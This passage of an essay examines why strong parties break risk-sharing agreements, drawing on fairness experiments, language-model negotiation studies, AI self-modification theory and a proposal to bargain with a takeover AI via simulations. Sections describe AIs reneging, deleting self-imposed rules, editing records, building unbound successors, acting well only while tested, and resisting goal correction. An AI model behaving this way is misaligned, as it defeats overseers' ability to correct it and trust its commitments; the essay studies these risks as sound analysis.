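The temporary penalty denies the breaker help when it is weak. This party is never weak, so it can refuse to pay every year without the penalty ever affecting it. Reducing the transfer doesn't solve this, because refusing to pay even a tenth of a unit would still leave the party better off every year.

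To deter a permanently strong party, the weak party would need to be able to take or destroy what the strong party already has. Even then, the weak party might not want to do so. Suppose it can spoil 0.6 units of the strong party's goods at a loss of 0.1 units of its own. If the strong party refuses to make the agreed transfer in a single round, carrying out the threat leaves the strong party with 0.9 units instead of 1.5 and the weak party with 0.4 instead of 0.5. Both would rather cancel the threat, so the strong party has little reason to believe it.

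## What do people and AI agents do once they know their position?

The strong party in the example with 1.5 and 0.5 units of goods reneges because it wants to keep its goods. But people also renege when they have nothing to gain, because a result that seemed fair beforehand looks unfair once it has happened. Before a draw they may ask only for equal chances (ex ante fairness), but afterwards they may ask for equal shares (ex post fairness).

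### One treat and two children

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected to Harsanyi's theory on grounds of ex ante fairness. Suppose a society can give a benefit to only one of two people and thinks the two results equally good. It can give the benefit to one of them outright or toss a fair coin. Harsanyi's theory ranks policies by the expected value of their results, which is the same for both options. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives both people a chance.

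*When Fair Isn't Fair* (Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues, 2020) retells a story by the economist Mark Machina about what can happen after such a toss. A mother has one treat, which she can't divide between her children, Abby and Ben. She would rather toss a coin than just give it to either of them. Abby wins the toss. Ben argues that his mother should toss again, because she prefers a toss to giving Abby the treat. She tells him that he has had his chance.

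Ben's request for another toss makes sense if his mother looks only at the chances that remain. Suppose she values a situation at *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is Abby's chance of getting the treat. After Abby wins, *p* is 1 and the value is 0, and another toss would return *p* to ½ and raise the value to ¼. But if the mother always gives Ben a second toss when he loses the first, his chance from the start was ¾, because he wins the first toss half the time and the second toss half of the remaining time. If she gives another toss to whichever child has just lost, nobody ever gets the treat, just as Binmore's large transfer never takes effect when anyone can demand a fresh draw.

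The mother can refuse Ben consistently only if she takes into account the chance he had before the toss, as McClennen's resolute chooser would. She doesn't want the treat herself, so only her concern for fairness tempts her to toss again. Here the loser wants to reopen the arrangement, whereas in the farmers' agreement the winner does.

### Twenty lottery tickets

Andreoni and colleagues tested how 702 subjects at the University of California, San Diego, behaved in the mother's position. In each task, 20 lottery tickets gave two poor Kenyan families a chance at a $10 donation. A computer had already divided ten of the tickets between the families, and the subject divided the other ten. Subjects received $15 whatever they chose, so they had no stake in which family won.

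Suppose the computer has given all ten of its tickets to family A, and a subject who wants equal chances gives all ten of hers to family B. She then learns that the winning ticket is one of hers, though not which one. Family B is certain to win unless she moves some tickets. If she moves five to family A, the two families now have equal chances. But if she always does this, family A wins whenever one of the computer's tickets wins and half the time when one of hers does, so its chance from the start was 75 per cent.

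In the main experiment, 239 subjects made four such allocations before the draw. When the winning ticket was one of a subject's own, the experimenters unexpectedly told the subject and asked them to confirm or revise the allocation. In 44 per cent of cases, by far the most common pattern, subjects first evened out the chances over all 20 tickets, then switched to an equal split of their own ten. In 17 per cent of cases, they chose the ex ante fair allocation and kept it, as the mother did.

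Subjects who had already practised dividing tickets after a draw still revised 53 to 70 per cent of their choices, compared with 68 per cent for those who had not, so they were not revising merely because the situation was new to them. Their preferences were also fairly strong. In a separate test, Andreoni and colleagues offered to add $5 to the $10 prize if subjects who had just made an ex ante allocation would move all their tickets to the family they had favoured less, and nearly half refused.

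### A change of mind, or the same rule applied twice?

Someone who revises this way may be inconsistent, as the mother would be if she gave in to Ben. She wants the families to have equal chances, but at each moment she looks only at the chances that remain. If she knows this about herself, she should want to remove her opportunity to revise.

Or she may be following a fixed rule, such as "when luck favours one of two equally deserving families, even things out". Before the draw, she follows it by balancing the computer's tickets with her own. After the draw, only her own tickets matter, so she follows it by splitting them equally. She does not think she has changed her mind, and she would object to anything that prevented her from revising her choice. Andreoni and colleagues call this approach "deontological" because it judges an act by whether it follows a rule, not by its results.

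| What the subject is doing | Revises after the draw? | Wants to be bound beforehand? | What she plans before the draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeking equal chances, judged afresh each time | Yes | Yes, if she foresees revising | Keep the first allocation |
| Following a rule to even out luck | Yes | No | Split her own tickets equally |
| Always judging from the starting point | No | Has no preference | Keep the first allocation |

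To separate these explanations, Andreoni and colleagues let 72 subjects revise their allocations for four rounds, then offered them the chance to give up that option. Subjects chose to be bound 41 per cent of the time and to stay free 30 per cent, and otherwise said they did not care. The overall preference for being bound seems to favour the first explanation, but the subjects who most wanted to be bound had never revised, and they may only have wanted to avoid answering twice. Those who had twice switched from the ex ante fair allocation to the equal split chose to stay free more than half the time and to be bound only 17 per cent of the time. Subjects who stayed free revised 85 per cent of their allocations.

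Some people did seem to want to stop themselves from switching later. When subjects could bind themselves, they switched from ex ante to ex post fairness in 17 per cent of cases, down from 37 per cent. They chose the ex ante fair allocation and kept it in 35 per cent of cases, up from 17 per cent.

Before the draw, another 46 subjects had to give instructions for the case in which the winning ticket was one of theirs. A subject who wants equal chances from the start should repeat her first allocation, since it already settles which family wins with each ticket. But 57 per cent of the instructions split the tickets equally, and only 16 per cent kept the chances equal over all 20 tickets. These figures are close to the 53 and 15 per cent among subjects who made their final choice after the draw, so people planned the apparent reversal in advance.

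Andreoni and colleagues conclude that the most common attitude is a stable preference for a simple rule, though they accept that some subjects are inconsistent. They call the rule naive, partly because people may not notice that applying it twice favours one family. In a final survey, no subject mentioned any tension between the two choices, and several said they had followed the same principle both times. The planning test seems to me better evidence than the choice to be bound, because it doesn't depend on guessing why someone wanted to answer only once. But the test was small, and asking for separate instructions may have suggested to subjects that they ought to change something.

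### What a change of standard does to an agreement

In the farmers' agreement, an equal split is fair both ex ante and ex post. Both farmers have the same prospects in spring and get the same amount of grain in winter, so a fair-minded farmer has no reason to change his mind after the harvest. The two standards conflict when an agreement divides chances instead of goods. If two states draw lots for a territory that can't be divided, as in Powell's example, the loser can say that the result is unfair even though the draw was fair.

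A change to the ex post standard therefore helps the weak party. A strong party that wants to keep everything may prefer the ex ante standard and argue that the outcome is fair because both farmers had the same chance of a good harvest. This is a poor excuse if the strong party promised to share, but it may convince someone looking for a reason not to share. Andreoni and colleagues leave open whether people with a stake in the result would keep switching between the two standards or settle on whichever suited them.

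Societies can also move from one standard to the other. Andreoni and colleagues give the example of health insurance. A society might think it fair that everyone can buy insurance at an ordinary price before falling ill. Some people don't buy it and then fall ill, and insurers will cover them only at a very high price. The society may now think this unfair and require insurers to charge the sick no more than the healthy. But if people expect this, they have less reason to buy insurance while healthy, so a larger share of insurers' customers will be sick. People in Kydland and Prescott's flood plain example also act early on what they expect others to consider right later.

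### Choosing a rule, then learning one's place

Subjects in the ticket experiment decided for other people, but Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) asked people to choose a rule that would affect themselves. They later asked whether participants would choose it again in a new position. Their paper, *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, reports five online studies with 2,508 participants in total.

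Each participant harvested trees in a group of four with the help of an AI assistant, and expected a bonus for every tree in their own harvest. The other three members were computer programs, though in four of the studies participants believed they were people. The four fields ranged from sparse to dense. Participants chose whether the assistant would help those with the worst fields or gather as many trees as possible by helping those with the best fields. Some chose before learning which field they had, and others chose after.

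People behind the veil were more likely to choose to help the worst-off in four of the five studies. The exception was a study that labelled the rules only "Principle A" and "Principle B". Weidinger and colleagues note that earlier veil experiments by the political scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer, collected in *Choosing Justice* (1992), instead found support for mixed rules that guarantee a minimum and otherwise favour a larger total. The utilitarian rule with a floor, which Waldron used against Rawls, is one such rule.

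After the harvest, Weidinger and colleagues gave each participant a new field at random and asked which rule they would choose for another round. The participants most like the strong party were those who had chosen to help the worst-off, had been among the worst-off themselves, and now had a good field. In the second study, 66 per cent of these participants chose the same rule again if they had first chosen behind the veil, compared with 30 per cent if they had known their field. Among people who had chosen the largest harvest and now had a poor field, 29 per cent of those who had chosen behind the veil kept their rule, as did 33 per cent of those who had known their field.

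It is encouraging that two-thirds kept a rule that no longer favoured them. Reputation can't explain it, because the experimenters had told participants that nobody else would learn who had chosen the rule. Those who had explained their first choice in terms of fairness were also more likely to keep it. But keeping the rule cost them very little:

- The second round was hypothetical, and the harvest bonus was at most £1.50 even in the real one.
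- The rule only withheld the assistant's extra help from people with good fields. It did not take away any trees they had harvested themselves.
- These participants had just been badly placed and had received the assistant's help. A farmer whose first harvest is good has had no such experience.

The gap between 66 and 30 per cent may also exaggerate the effect of the veil, because part of it may reflect who chose to help the worst-off rather than any change the veil made in them. Someone who knows he has a poor field may choose this rule only because he is one of the worst-off, and he will switch when he gets a good field. Behind the veil, more of the people who choose it do so because they think it is fair.

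In the example with 1.5 and 0.5 units, suppose 66 per cent of strong parties would pay without enforcement. A party that always pays when strong can expect a utility of ½ × 0.34 × ln 0.5 = −0.118, slightly better than the −0.144 it can expect without an agreement. If only 30 per cent of strong parties would pay, it can expect −0.243 and should refuse to sign. But strong parties would have to give up a third of their income to keep their word, and a hypothetical choice about an assistant's help is weak evidence that two-thirds of them would do it.

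In 2016 Stefan Trautmann and Gijs van de Kuilen ran an experiment closer to the farmers' situation. Two players helped divide an amount between themselves, and a random draw then favoured one of them. According to Andreoni and colleagues, players revised their earlier choices after the draw, but only with modest frequency. The experiment could not separate changes in what players thought fair from self-interest, which could have affected the revisions in several ways. After the draw, a player could no longer earn kindness from the other, and he might have found a way to justify keeping more. He might also have changed his mind about what the other player would do.

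Gary Charness and Garance Genicot studied risk sharing in the laboratory in 2009. Pairs of subjects received random incomes and could give each other money, but nobody required them to. Subjects did share, and they gave more when their pair was more likely to play another round. Like the data from Indian villages, these results fit the theory of self-enforcing agreements, and here the experimenters could set the chance of meeting again.

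### Promises and contracts between language models

Language models can now negotiate and act for their users, so researchers can test them in similar ways. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) had six models play a two-player board game, each against a copy of itself. Players cross a small grid of red and blue squares, giving up a chip of the matching colour for each square. One player starts with red chips and the other with blue, and both have a few green chips for the green goal. A player scores 20 points for reaching the goal, plus 5 for each chip left over, and nothing otherwise.

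On 20 of the 80 boards, each player could reach the goal alone, and on another 20 each needed the other's help. On the remaining 40, only the red player could reach the goal alone. If both routes on one of these 40 boards are six squares long and the blue player needs one red chip, the red player scores 70 and the blue player 0 when they ignore each other. If the red player pays for the square that needs that chip, it scores 65 and the blue player 75. They can both gain if the blue player pays for two squares on the red player's route in return, which gives the red player 75 and the blue player 65.

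In the main version of the game, players could promise to pay for each other's later moves, but the promises weren't binding. The table shows how often promised payments weren't made and how often both players reached the goal.

| Model | Promised payments that did not arrive | Games in which both reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 1% | 82% |
| Llama Maverick | 13% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 | 23% | 43% |
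| Qwen-3-235B | 39% | 44% |
| Llama Scout | 53% | 71% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 94% | 26% |
| Average | 32% | 60% |

These rates include payments that failed because the player had run out of chips, so they don't measure deliberate reneging alone. They also cover all the boards, not only those with a stronger player. Llama Scout broke promises more than twice as often as GPT-4.1, yet its copies reached the goal together much more often. Cooperation among these agents therefore depends on finding and accepting useful trades as well as keeping promises.

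Each model's partner was as similar to it as possible, which is a strong reason to keep a promise under updateless reasoning. But Qwen-3-30B still failed often, so similarity alone does not make partners reliable.

Wyse and colleagues then let the players negotiate a contract before moving. In the most successful version, another model turned the agreed terms into a list of squares, and a program transferred the chips automatically. A player that could not make a transfer it owed scored 0 for the whole game. With these contracts, the two players' combined score rose from 77 to 89 per cent of the maximum.

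A contract in ordinary language worked less well. Before each move, the judging model reread the negotiation and decided whether the agreement covered that move. On boards where each player needed the other, both reached the goal in 46 per cent of games with ordinary-language contracts, compared with 61 per cent with no contract and 79 per cent with the automatic one. Both kinds of contract covered about the same number of squares, usually not quite enough. Players with an ordinary-language contract made fewer further trades, often because they thought the contract had settled everything. An enforced agreement can therefore do harm if it is incomplete and the parties stop dealing with each other outside it.

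On the 40 unequal boards, automatic contracts raised the weaker player's average score by 68 per cent and made no significant difference to the stronger player's. The contracts therefore protected the weaker player, but a self-interested stronger player had no clear reason to sign one. Without contracts, no model found a deal on these boards that left both players better off than playing alone. When Wyse and colleagues let players trade the points awarded for reaching the goal, instead of chips, the terms became more unequal. In 39 per cent of cases on the unequal boards, only one player was due any points from the other. A stronger player that made a take-it-or-leave-it offer came out 7.4 points ahead on average.

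This experiment compares promises with enforcement, but it does not test an agreement made behind a veil of ignorance. The red player knows from the start that it is strong, so a contract does not insure it against being weak. To test the farmers' problem, experimenters would need to have the models negotiate before randomly choosing which one gets the easier route. They could then compare how much the strong players gave up under a promise and under a contract. All six models date from 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

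### Agreements that agents lose track of

An agent can also break an agreement without deciding that it would be better off doing so. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026), pairs of language models shared a limited stock of resources over four rounds. Each agent needed certain mixtures of resources for its own projects. In each round, the two could exchange messages and then chose their purchases separately. If together they bought more of any resource than was available, neither earned anything.

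When the agents' goals conflicted most, pairs that could talk achieved 63 per cent of the best possible joint reward, compared with 18 per cent for pairs that could not. But in 17 per cent of all 2,880 rounds, at least one agent said publicly what it would take and then did something materially different without warning. This happened in 42 per cent of the rounds in which the agents took too much, and in only 7 per cent of those in which they found the best joint outcome. Another language model identified these cases by labelling the transcripts, and its labels agreed moderately well with human ones on a sample of 40 rounds. It also counted clear statements of intent that the partner had not accepted, so the 17 per cent is not purely a rate of broken agreements.

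In one round, an agent proposed to take 2 units of stone and 8 of wood, leaving its partner 8 of stone and the remaining 2 of wood. The partner agreed. When buying, the first agent calculated that 10 units of wood would let it complete its best project twice. It bought all 10, the pair's combined purchases exceeded the supply, and both earned nothing. In its private reasoning, the agent did not mention the agreement it had proposed a few messages earlier.

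In other cases, an agent abandoned its plan once it noticed a more rewarding one, which is closer to reneging. Yao and colleagues did not separate these cases from those where an agent lost track of the agreement. Neither agent in their game was stronger, so the study can't show whether strength makes a model more likely to break its word.

A penalty can deter an agent that weighs its promise against a better offer, but it does little to stop one that has lost track of its promise. More information about the partner did not help much either. When Yao and colleagues showed one pairing of models each other's projects in full, the agents misunderstood each other far less often, but the share of rounds with an abandoned commitment fell only from 14.8 to 13.8 per cent.

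## Can an AI bind itself, and can it undo the binding?

An AI is a program, so people or other AIs may be able to read its code, run copies of it to see what they do, and write a promise into its code. A farmer can't show his neighbour the part of his mind that will decide next winter whether to hand over the grain, or rebuild that part so that it is certain to agree. An AI may be able to write the promise into its own code, but then it can probably also remove it.

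Suppose the two parties in the 1.5/0.5 example are AIs that can edit their own code. Each wants goods only for itself, and neither knows yet which will be strong. Either AI could change its goals so that it wants to pay. It could instead keep its goals and add a rule that stops it from refusing, or publish a program that will make the decision in its place. In each case, the commitment works only if the AI would leave it in place after learning that it is strong.

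### Changing what the AI wants

The strong party in the example pays willingly if it weights the weak party's utility at more than about 0.585 times its own. Suppose an AI rewrites its goals before learning its role, so that it gives the other party's utility a weight of 0.6. If it turns out to be strong, paying is worth 0 to it and refusing is worth 0.405 − 0.6 × 0.693 = −0.011, so it pays.

It could then set the weight back to zero and keep its goods. But when it decides whether to do this, it still cares about the weak party. It can foresee that its edited self would refuse to hand over the goods, which is the worse outcome by its present goals, so it leaves those goals as they are.

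Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) proved a general version of this in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. In their model, each action an agent takes combines something it does in the world with a choice of the policy or goals it will use at the next step. A "realistic" agent correctly predicts how editing itself will change its later behaviour, and it judges the results by its current goals. Any version such an agent turns itself into will serve the original goals as well as the original agent would have.

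In their example, an AI plays chess through a text interface and wants the reward that comes from winning. It discovers a bug that lets it type a command setting its own satisfaction to the maximum, whatever happens on the board. A realistic agent doesn't use the command, because its later self would stop trying to win. A "hedonistic" agent, which judges each future moment by whatever goals it will have at that moment, uses it at once. An "ignorant" agent judges by its present goals but doesn't foresee that an edit will change what it does later, so it has no preference and may damage itself by accident.

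Whether a promise lasts also depends on whether the agent is realistic or hedonistic. Suppose an AI's goals include a utility loss of 0.5 for breaking its word. A realistic agent that turns out strong gets 0 from keeping its word and 0.405 − 0.5 = −0.095 from breaking it, so it keeps its word. It also keeps the penalty in its goals, since removing it would lead to a broken promise. A hedonistic agent deletes the penalty, keeps the goods it promised and enjoys the full 0.405. Even a realistic agent will get round the penalty if its designers attached it to an internal signal, something like guilt, because the agent can switch off the signal.

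The proof by Everitt and colleagues rules out a realistic agent giving itself a new goal only if what the agent observes does not depend on how it has edited itself. That assumption fails when a partner reads the agent's code and signs only with agents that have changed their goals. An AI can therefore gain by adopting a goal of keeping its word before the roles are known. In a single round, the weak party can no longer respond once the strong one knows its role, so the assumption holds again and the AI keeps whatever goals it has by then.

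However, caring about the weak party is an imprecise way to commit. An AI that gives the other party's interests a weight of 0.6 will also give that party things the AI never promised. A goal of keeping promises is narrower, but its effect depends on what the AI counts as a promise.

### Adding a rule

An AI can bind itself more precisely with a rule. It keeps its selfish goals but installs a filter that rejects any action that would break the agreement. Before the roles are known, it has a reason to leave the filter in place if its partner is watching, because the agreement is worth 0 to it and having no agreement is worth −0.144. If it could remove the filter secretly, it would do so immediately and expect 0.203. Once it knows that it is strong, removing the filter brings it 0.405 even if everyone sees.

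A realistic agent that would protect its goals will therefore remove a rule that gets in their way. Everitt and colleagues point out that designers already rely on such rules. For example, an agent that explores sometimes tries actions that don't look best, which teaches it more about the world but usually lowers the reward it expects. A realistic agent may therefore turn itself into one that doesn't explore. If its designers meant its goals to change as it learned more about what they wanted, it may also freeze the goals it started with.

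The designers could add a second rule against deleting the first. The AI would still have several ways round it:

- **Editing by other means.** It can persuade an operator to change the code, or restore a backup copy from before it made the promise.
- **A successor.** It can build another AI with the same goals but without the rule, and let that one keep the goods.
- **Reinterpretation.** It can obey the rule while changing what its words cover, for example by recording a delivery that never took place.

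Reinterpretation can also undermine promises that an AI holds as goals. Everitt and colleagues note that their proof does not rule out the chess player altering the program that reports the state of the board. Similarly, an AI that wants its records to show that it has paid may alter them, and it will see no reason to change that goal.

An AI that wants to keep its promise also has to make sure that its successors will keep it. It might sincerely try to bind itself and fail. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, David Matolcsi remarks that an AI trying to change its own goals reliably would basically have to solve alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intended.

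Designers could also make a rule costly to remove. In the example, the AI keeps the rule if removing it would cost more than half a unit of goods, which is also the smallest fine that would make a court effective. But if the incomes turn out to be 150 and 50, half a unit would be too little to deter it. AI systems may need to make promises whose stakes nobody can estimate when the rule is installed.

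### Letting others read the program

In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz described another kind of commitment, which he called program equilibrium. Each player submits a program instead of choosing an action, and the program reads the other player's program before acting. In the sharing example, each party could submit this program before learning its role: "If the other program has the same text as this one, pay when strong. Otherwise, keep everything."

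| | Partner submits this program | Partner submits "always keep everything" |
|---|---|---|
| Party submits this program | 0 | −0.144 |
| Party submits "always keep everything" | −0.144 | −0.144 |

If both submit the program, each can expect 0. A party that submits anything else gets no help when it is weak, so the best it can expect is −0.144. Neither gains by changing its program alone, so the equal split can hold in a single round between two selfish parties, with no court and no future dealings.

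It is also fragile, because two programs with the same purpose will not cooperate if one has an extra comma. Caspar Oesterheld proposed a more forgiving program in 2019. With a small probability, it pays without checking its partner's program. Otherwise, it runs that program to see what the partner would do in the strong role, and does the same. The small probability keeps two such programs from running each other forever. If it is 5 per cent, the chain ends after about twenty runs on average, and both pay. A partner that never pays has an expected payoff of 0.05 × 0.203 − 0.95 × 0.144 = −0.127, which is worse than the 0 it would get by paying.

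Submitting "always keep everything" is also an equilibrium, so publishing programs makes sharing possible but doesn't guarantee it. The parties still have to settle on the same terms and know that the program they read is the one that will determine the outcome. If the strong party can swap its program after learning its role, it will, gaining 0.405. Publishing the code lets others read a promise, but the promise is binding because someone else runs the code. In the experiment by Wyse and colleagues, where automatic contracts between language models worked better than promises, the experimenters' software moved the chips and the models could not alter it.

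### Committing before finding out

Wei Dai's argument about selfish values implies that an AI that learns it is strong while still selfish will protect its selfishness. Anyone who wants it to bind itself therefore has to give it a reason to do so while it is uncertain of its strength.

Matolcsi's proposal is meant to create that uncertainty. In some possible futures, people build a superintelligence that shares their goals and go on to settle much of the universe. Matolcsi proposes that they spend a small part of their wealth on simulating civilisations that are about to build advanced AI. When a simulated AI seizes power, they would watch what it does next.

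The AI passes if it prevents anyone from building other dangerous AIs, otherwise leaves people alone, and then rewrites itself so that it will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It must do this before it becomes smart or well-informed enough to expect to learn whether it is in a simulation. If it passes, the people give it ten real planets. If it harms people or starts testing whether its world is real, they stop it, and the most it can expect is a computer to run on.

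An AI that has taken over the real Earth would have to give some probability *q* to being in one of these simulations. Suppose it wants as many planets as possible. If it spares people, it loses one planet with probability 1 − *q* and gains ten with probability *q*, so it should spare them if 10*q* is greater than 1 − *q*, or *q* is above one in eleven. Once it knows that it is real, it would lose a planet by sparing people and gain nothing. The real AI is the strong party here, and the rewrite holds it to the bargain it preferred before it knew it was real.

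An AI that leaves people alive may lose more from delay than from giving up the planet. Sparing them could delay its expansion into space, and distant galaxies move out of reach every year. Matolcsi cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that a year's delay loses about one part in five billion of the reachable universe. Allowing for rival aliens, Matolcsi puts the loss at no more than one part in a hundred million. That is far more than ten planets, so people would have to offer much more to an AI that cared about delay, which he thinks they could do. He accepts that the offer would do little to prevent killing during the takeover, because an AI would risk losing a few of its ten planets to improve its chance of winning.

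### Objections to the proposal

In the replies to *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Lucius Bushnaq pointed out that an AI that had taken over the universe could also run simulations. It could simulate many young AIs to convince its own younger self that it need not fear human judges. Suppose people had a 1 per cent chance of keeping control and would run a million simulations if they did. The AI would then need to run only about 10,000 if it won for a young AI to think it equally likely to be in a simulation run by the AI as in one run by people. Bushnaq expected that the numbers of simulations would make no difference in the end, and that what people could get from the AI would depend on their chance of winning and how much they would give in return if they won.

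Matolcsi replied that running the simulations takes few resources and that the main use of resources is rewarding the AIs inside them. An AI that values every planet equally would not give up several planets to gain one, but many people would give up several to save Earth. He largely agreed that an ideal reasoner would consider the expected reward and ignore the number of simulations. But he thought the first AI to seize power might not be an ideal reasoner, and that the likelihood of being in a simulation might sway it more than an abstract trade would.

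There is also disagreement about when the AI would have to commit. One participant argued that the AI can't know from the outset that people would never have managed to control it. It would have to study them first, so the simulators could require it to commit before it does. Oliver Habryka answered that superintelligences bargaining with each other can take as long as they like. Under Matolcsi's rules, an AI that delays fails the test. Whether that matters to the AI depends on how likely it thinks the test is, which it would have to judge without investigating.

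The people who survive may also renege, like the surviving civilisations in Greenblatt's insurance deal. Matolcsi feared that after a million years of safety he would find the payment pointless, and he described his commitment as his present self yelling at his future self. Wei Dai compared this to a child who vows to spend all his money on comic books and action figures when he is rich, then ignores the vow as an adult. Matolcsi thought the adult might well honour the vow if it covered only a hundred-millionth of his money. Dai replied that people's wants level off now because they run out of useful things to buy, but people who valued every extra galaxy equally would notice even that fraction.

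Buck Shlegeris thought people should commit only to considering the argument carefully later, because such bargains could be dangerous in ways nobody yet understands. Matolcsi was reluctant to promise only this, because his future self would have nothing left to lose and, even after thinking carefully, might conclude that he should keep the planets.

### Can the weak party check?

A binding commitment gives the weak party little comfort if it can't tell whether the strong party has really made one. A modern AI system consists mostly of numbers that its developers produced by training rather than by writing instructions, so there is usually no line of code that contains the promise. Someone can read every number and still not be able to reliably predict what the system will do in a situation it has never faced.

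An AI can deceive others even if its code is readable, because it may show one program and run another, or keep an unbound copy elsewhere. As with Gauthier's agents, a party that only pretends to be bound gains more from looking trustworthy than an honest one does. The strong party is also likely to be better at inspecting and concealing. A strong AI may be able to examine a weaker program thoroughly, but people have no such advantage over a more capable AI.

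Running a copy of the AI to see how it behaves when strong may not help either, because a capable AI may recognise the test and behave well until it is over. Matolcsi's proposal uses the AI's suspicion that it is being tested. An AI that can never rule out a test has a reason to keep behaving well until its promise is part of its goals.

Li (2026), in *Hidden Commitment Power is Powerless*, gives a reason to think an AI gains nothing from a binding it can't demonstrate. Li models contracts and does not discuss AI. In the main example, a borrower offers an interest rate, an investor decides how much to lend, and the borrower either repays or defaults. If she defaults, a court seizes her other assets and gives them to the investor, so a borrower with more to lose can credibly promise more.

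Suppose investors can see what each borrower owns. A borrower with assets of 0.24 can credibly offer 20 per cent interest, borrows 0.2, and gains 0.16. One with assets of 0.75 or more can credibly offer 50 per cent, borrows 0.5, and gains 0.25. If assets are private, both gain 0.16, because investors can't take a generous offer as a sign of wealth. If they did, the poorer borrower would copy the richer one's offer, take the larger loan and default.

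The two could instead make the same generous offer, and investors could lend somewhat less to allow for defaults. Li shows that this arrangement fails too. A borrower who plans to default cares only about the size of the loan, because she will never pay the interest. A borrower who means to repay can therefore do better by offering a slightly lower rate for a slightly smaller loan, since investors can work out that nobody planning to default would make that offer. Everyone ends up borrowing on terms that even the poorest would honour.

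Information about a borrower helps her only if it rules out the worst case, however rare the poorest borrowers are. Li applies this to credit ratings, where each borrower gets the terms that suit the weakest member of her grade. If the result carries over to AI, an inspection would improve the terms people could safely offer an AI by ruling out the possibility that it cannot bind itself at all. Raising their confidence in its promise from 50 to 90 per cent would not improve the terms while that possibility remained.

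The parties in Li's model deal only once, and Li notes that earlier models of repeated relationships found that private information about commitment does affect contracts. Li's result also depends on how investors interpret unexpected offers. It still gives an honest AI a strong reason to want inspection, because without inspection the AI would get the same terms as a dishonest one.

### An AI that serves both parties

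Parties who don't trust each other might build a single AI to carry out their agreement. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, studied how such an AI should behave if the parties disagree about what will happen. He had in mind two countries that could either share one powerful system or race to build their own.

In his example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20, and none at 0. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the robot's camera will see the cake as red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will see green. If the robot always halves the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice on red and to Bob on green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both would sign the second agreement, which amounts to a bet about the colour.

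An agreement is efficient if no change could make one party better off by its own estimate without making the other worse off. Critch proved that under every efficient agreement, the robot gives each party a weight and, after each observation, multiplies that weight by the probability the party had given to what the robot saw. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the robot sees red, the weights become 0.9 to 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, while halving it scores 20.

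Small disagreements add up. If Alice gives each of ten observations a probability of 0.6 and Bob gives each 0.5, Alice ends up with about 86 per cent of the weight. Fixed weights are efficient if the parties have the same beliefs, the case Harsanyi's theory covers. *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) presents the result as an extension of his formula to parties who disagree and expect to learn more.

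The farmers agree to share because each fears a bad harvest, whereas Alice and Bob agree to bet because each expects to win. When the robot sees red, Bob learns that he is the weak party and that the agreement gives him nothing. He would rather have half the cake, so he now has a reason to want the robot reprogrammed. If the robot will make many more decisions, his reduced weight will put him at a disadvantage in all of them. Unlike the strong farmer, Bob is tempted to renege because he has lost, and he is sure to feel that his agreement was based on a mistake.

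A robot that simply has these weighted goals will not help Bob. If it is a realistic agent in Everitt and colleagues' sense, it will resist his attempts to change it, so it will enforce the agreement better than a human judge who might take pity on him. Bob would have to disable it, build a rival or get Alice to release him. Parties who doubt that the loser would accept the result could tell the robot always to halve the cake, which means each gives up an expected 7 but neither loses a bet.

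Critch's result assumes that each party knows what the other believes and does not want to change its own beliefs in response. He notes that without these conditions, the parties may seek better terms by misstating their beliefs or exaggerating what they could get without an agreement. So the parties would need some way to check each other's claims, as well as the robot's code.

### When the binding is too strong

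An AI's ability to bind itself can also hurt the people it was meant to protect. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), Lewis Hammond and colleagues warn that AI systems able to make credible promises could also make credible threats, and that a firm commitment can turn out to be a mistake.

The weak party could benefit from this power. If it could bind itself to spoil 0.6 units of the strong party's goods unless the strong party handed over its half unit, the threat that failed earlier would work. The strong party would comply and keep 1 unit, since refusing would leave it with 0.9. This is true even of a party that will always be strong.

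But the strong party could make threats as well. It could bind itself to destroy 0.3 of the weak party's 0.5 units unless the weak party hands over 0.2. The weak party would keep 0.3 by complying and only 0.2 by refusing, so it complies. The strong party loses nothing by making the threat as long as it works. If both sides can bind themselves, they may end up like two drivers in Chicken who both commit to driving straight.

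Whatever makes an AI's promises harder to break also makes its mistakes harder to correct. Everitt and colleagues warn that if designers give a realistic agent the wrong goals, it will resist their attempts to correct those goals. A promise to leave people free on Earth for a billion years would bind the AI to its first understanding of "free" and "harm". Matolcsi would give ten planets to an AI that left people alone, but at most two planets to an AI that killed them and kept simulations of their minds running. If an AI had bound itself to an understanding that allowed the second outcome, it might kill people without breaking its promise.

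The parties can allow for mistakes by giving someone the power to amend the promise, but that person then becomes the obvious target for a strong party that wants to be released. Requiring the weak party's consent to amendments protects the weak party only if the strong party can't get that consent by threats or deception, and a much more capable AI might be able to get it either way.
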